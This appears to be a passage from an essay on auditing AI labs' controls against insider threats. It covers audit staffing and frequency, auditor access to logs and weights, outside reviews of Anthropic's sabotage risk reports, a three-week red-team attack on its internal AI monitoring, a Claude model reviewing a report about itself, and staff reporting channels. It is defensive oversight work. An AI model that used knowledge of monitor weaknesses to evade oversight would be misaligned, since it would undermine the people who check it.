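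In their proposal, the head of audit answers to the board or its audit committee, and the board approves the yearly audit plan. This keeps a research lead from cancelling an awkward audit, though it does less against an executive who controls the board. The lab can staff the audits in three ways:

- Its own employees know the systems and already work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may think the lab is marking its own homework.
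- An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the lab has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may also want to sell the lab other services.
- In a mixed arrangement, an employee runs the audits and brings in specialists for particular ones.

Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed arrangement because the head of audit can keep the most sensitive material from the specialists. They also want a cooling-off period before anyone audits a control they recently helped to design. This matters at a lab because the people best able to audit the controls on weight access may be the ones who built them.

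How often to audit something depends on how quickly it changes. In most industries, auditors check high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues think this suits a lab's governance and its more stable systems, but they would audit the riskiest areas every three or six months after a serious incident, and use quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. With yearly audits, a fault that starts at a random time lasts six months on average before an auditor arrives. Software can compare the approved exemptions with those actually in place every night, so there is no good reason to do this only once a year.

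The hardest trade-off is how much to show auditors. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information: structural (such as organisation charts), procedural (how a control should work), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and weights). An auditor who sees only the first two can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether anyone follows it. Giving an auditor access to everything creates another insider who could steal the weights or sell a list of the lab's weak points.

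For separation of duties, this conflict is less serious than it looks, because an auditor can check who opened the weights without being able to open them. A read-only copy of the permission lists and access logs is enough for most of the four steps. That copy is still worth stealing, and Gomez and colleagues put logs in the same category as weights, as the most sensitive information, so the auditor should read it in a monitored room or session, for a limited time. OpenAI did something similar when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examine the private reasoning of two of its models, with limits on how much Apollo could read and for how long.

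### What outsiders have checked

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first, a trial run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models to be very low. Anthropic published reviews by its own staff and by METR alongside the report. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mostly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the underlying evidence.

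Anthropic again let METR read the redacted text of a later report, which covers the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that some places would benefit from more analysis. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. It concluded that the February 2026 risk report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) noted that METR had questioned the method of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

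So METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, which makes its agreement more credible. But these reviews mainly cover whether Anthropic's arguments about its models are sound. They don't establish whether an engineer at Anthropic could approve their own request for the weights.

METR came closer to an audit in February and March 2026, when a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use. They found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, but none as severe as those the company already knew about. That offers limited reassurance, because it means Anthropic was running a monitor it knew had severe weaknesses.

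A lab can also use such a test to estimate how many weaknesses remain unfound, if it doesn't tell the tester which ones it knows. Suppose it knows of 10, and the tester finds 4 of those plus 6 new ones. The tester has found 40 per cent of the known weaknesses, so the tester's 10 are perhaps 40 per cent of the total, which would then be 25. The lab and the tester have found 16 between them, which leaves about 9 that nobody has found. The true number is probably higher, because both will tend to find the easy ones.

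Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review of a risk report. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company.

The Next Web and Mowshowitz both pointed out that the trust had not used this power when the August 2026 report came out. Mowshowitz wants the trust to request a review next time. August would have been a good occasion, since Anthropic had just admitted that its February report overlooked a whole group of users. The trust could request a review automatically whenever Anthropic corrects an earlier rating, so that it doesn't have to decide each time.

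### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, review part of the August report in draft. Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or wrongly redacted anything the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model first noted its conflict of interest as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models", then called the draft candid and largely faithful.

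Anthropic published Claude's three criticisms. The first was that part of the draft was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second was that the argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data, and this mechanism had failed repeatedly. The third was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version. Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating.

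The model's criticisms are better evidence than its praise. A model with something to hide would have reason to call the draft faithful, and so might a model that had merely picked up its developer's view of itself. Neither would have an obvious reason to point out that a safeguard kept failing. A model can also search a company's internal messages in 24 minutes, which no human reviewer could do, and it could find contradictions that an outsider would never get to see.

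But Claude's review wasn't independent. Anthropic trained Claude, wrote its instructions, decided what it could read and controlled what the public saw of its answer. Claude also couldn't delay the report. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail, but it published anyway. Claude may have met the competence part of the bank regulators' test, but not the parts on incentives and influence. An outside auditor could repeat the exercise with another company's model, on records the auditor chose.

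### Reports from staff

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey, as well as John Walker's spying and the contractors who misused an Anthropic API key. A lab should so treat its reporting channel as a control and test it like its other controls, for example by submitting a planted report and timing the response.

Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy also covers retaliation against those who report them. Its main limitation may be that some security problems aren't breaches. Anthropic's security standard leaves out insiders with access to the weights, so an engineer who noticed an easy way for such a colleague to steal them might have no breach to report. An informal inquiry could help here, because the engineer doesn't have to be sure that anyone has broken a rule.

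Outsiders seldom learn whether anyone warned a company before something went wrong. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered whether anyone, inside or outside, had warned it of the danger.

People also need to believe that reporting is safe. A lab has to stop staff from giving out secrets, and someone can break a reasonable rule while raising a real concern. If the lab then dismisses that person, colleagues who can't tell whether the concern or the breach was the reason may keep quiet, whatever the lab intended.

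The lab could make such cases rarer by writing down what each employee may tell a named outside evaluator. Before managers can dismiss someone who has recently raised a safety concern, a board committee should have to agree, as it should before they can dismiss the reviewer who refuses a new model. This would slow down some justified dismissals, but the lab could protect its secrets by suspending the person's access to sensitive systems while the committee decides.

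The number of reports is a poor measure of whether the reporting channel works, since it can fall either because problems have become rarer or because staff are afraid to report them. An anonymous survey on whether staff would report a senior colleague is more informative.

### What only regulators see

A full account of a lab's controls against insiders would also help an insider get round them. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that labs report on insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from what they publish about misbehaving models. The annex would include the number of people at each level of access, vetting procedures, records of security violations, and defences against people who trick staff into giving them access.

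The argument for secrecy is strongest for details such as which traffic goes unmonitored or which approver works alone at night. It is weaker for totals, because knowing that 40 people can copy the weights, rather than 400, would tell the public a lot and help a thief little.

If all of it stays confidential, outsiders can't check whether access is shrinking, whether exemptions expire on time, or whether an advertised control has a major weakness. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, including two-party approval and limits on outbound data, but ai.rud.is points out that the company redacted caveats about six of them without saying which. A reader therefore can't tell whether two-party approval has a redacted caveat. Regulators could check some of this, but only if they have the staff to read the annex and the power to test what it describes.

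A trusted reviewer can check what a company has withheld from the public. Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages of its pilot report to METR and to its own internal reviewers, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. A lab could do the same with its insider controls and let the reviewer publish how many people have access, how many exemptions are past their expiry date, and how many of the forbidden requests got through.
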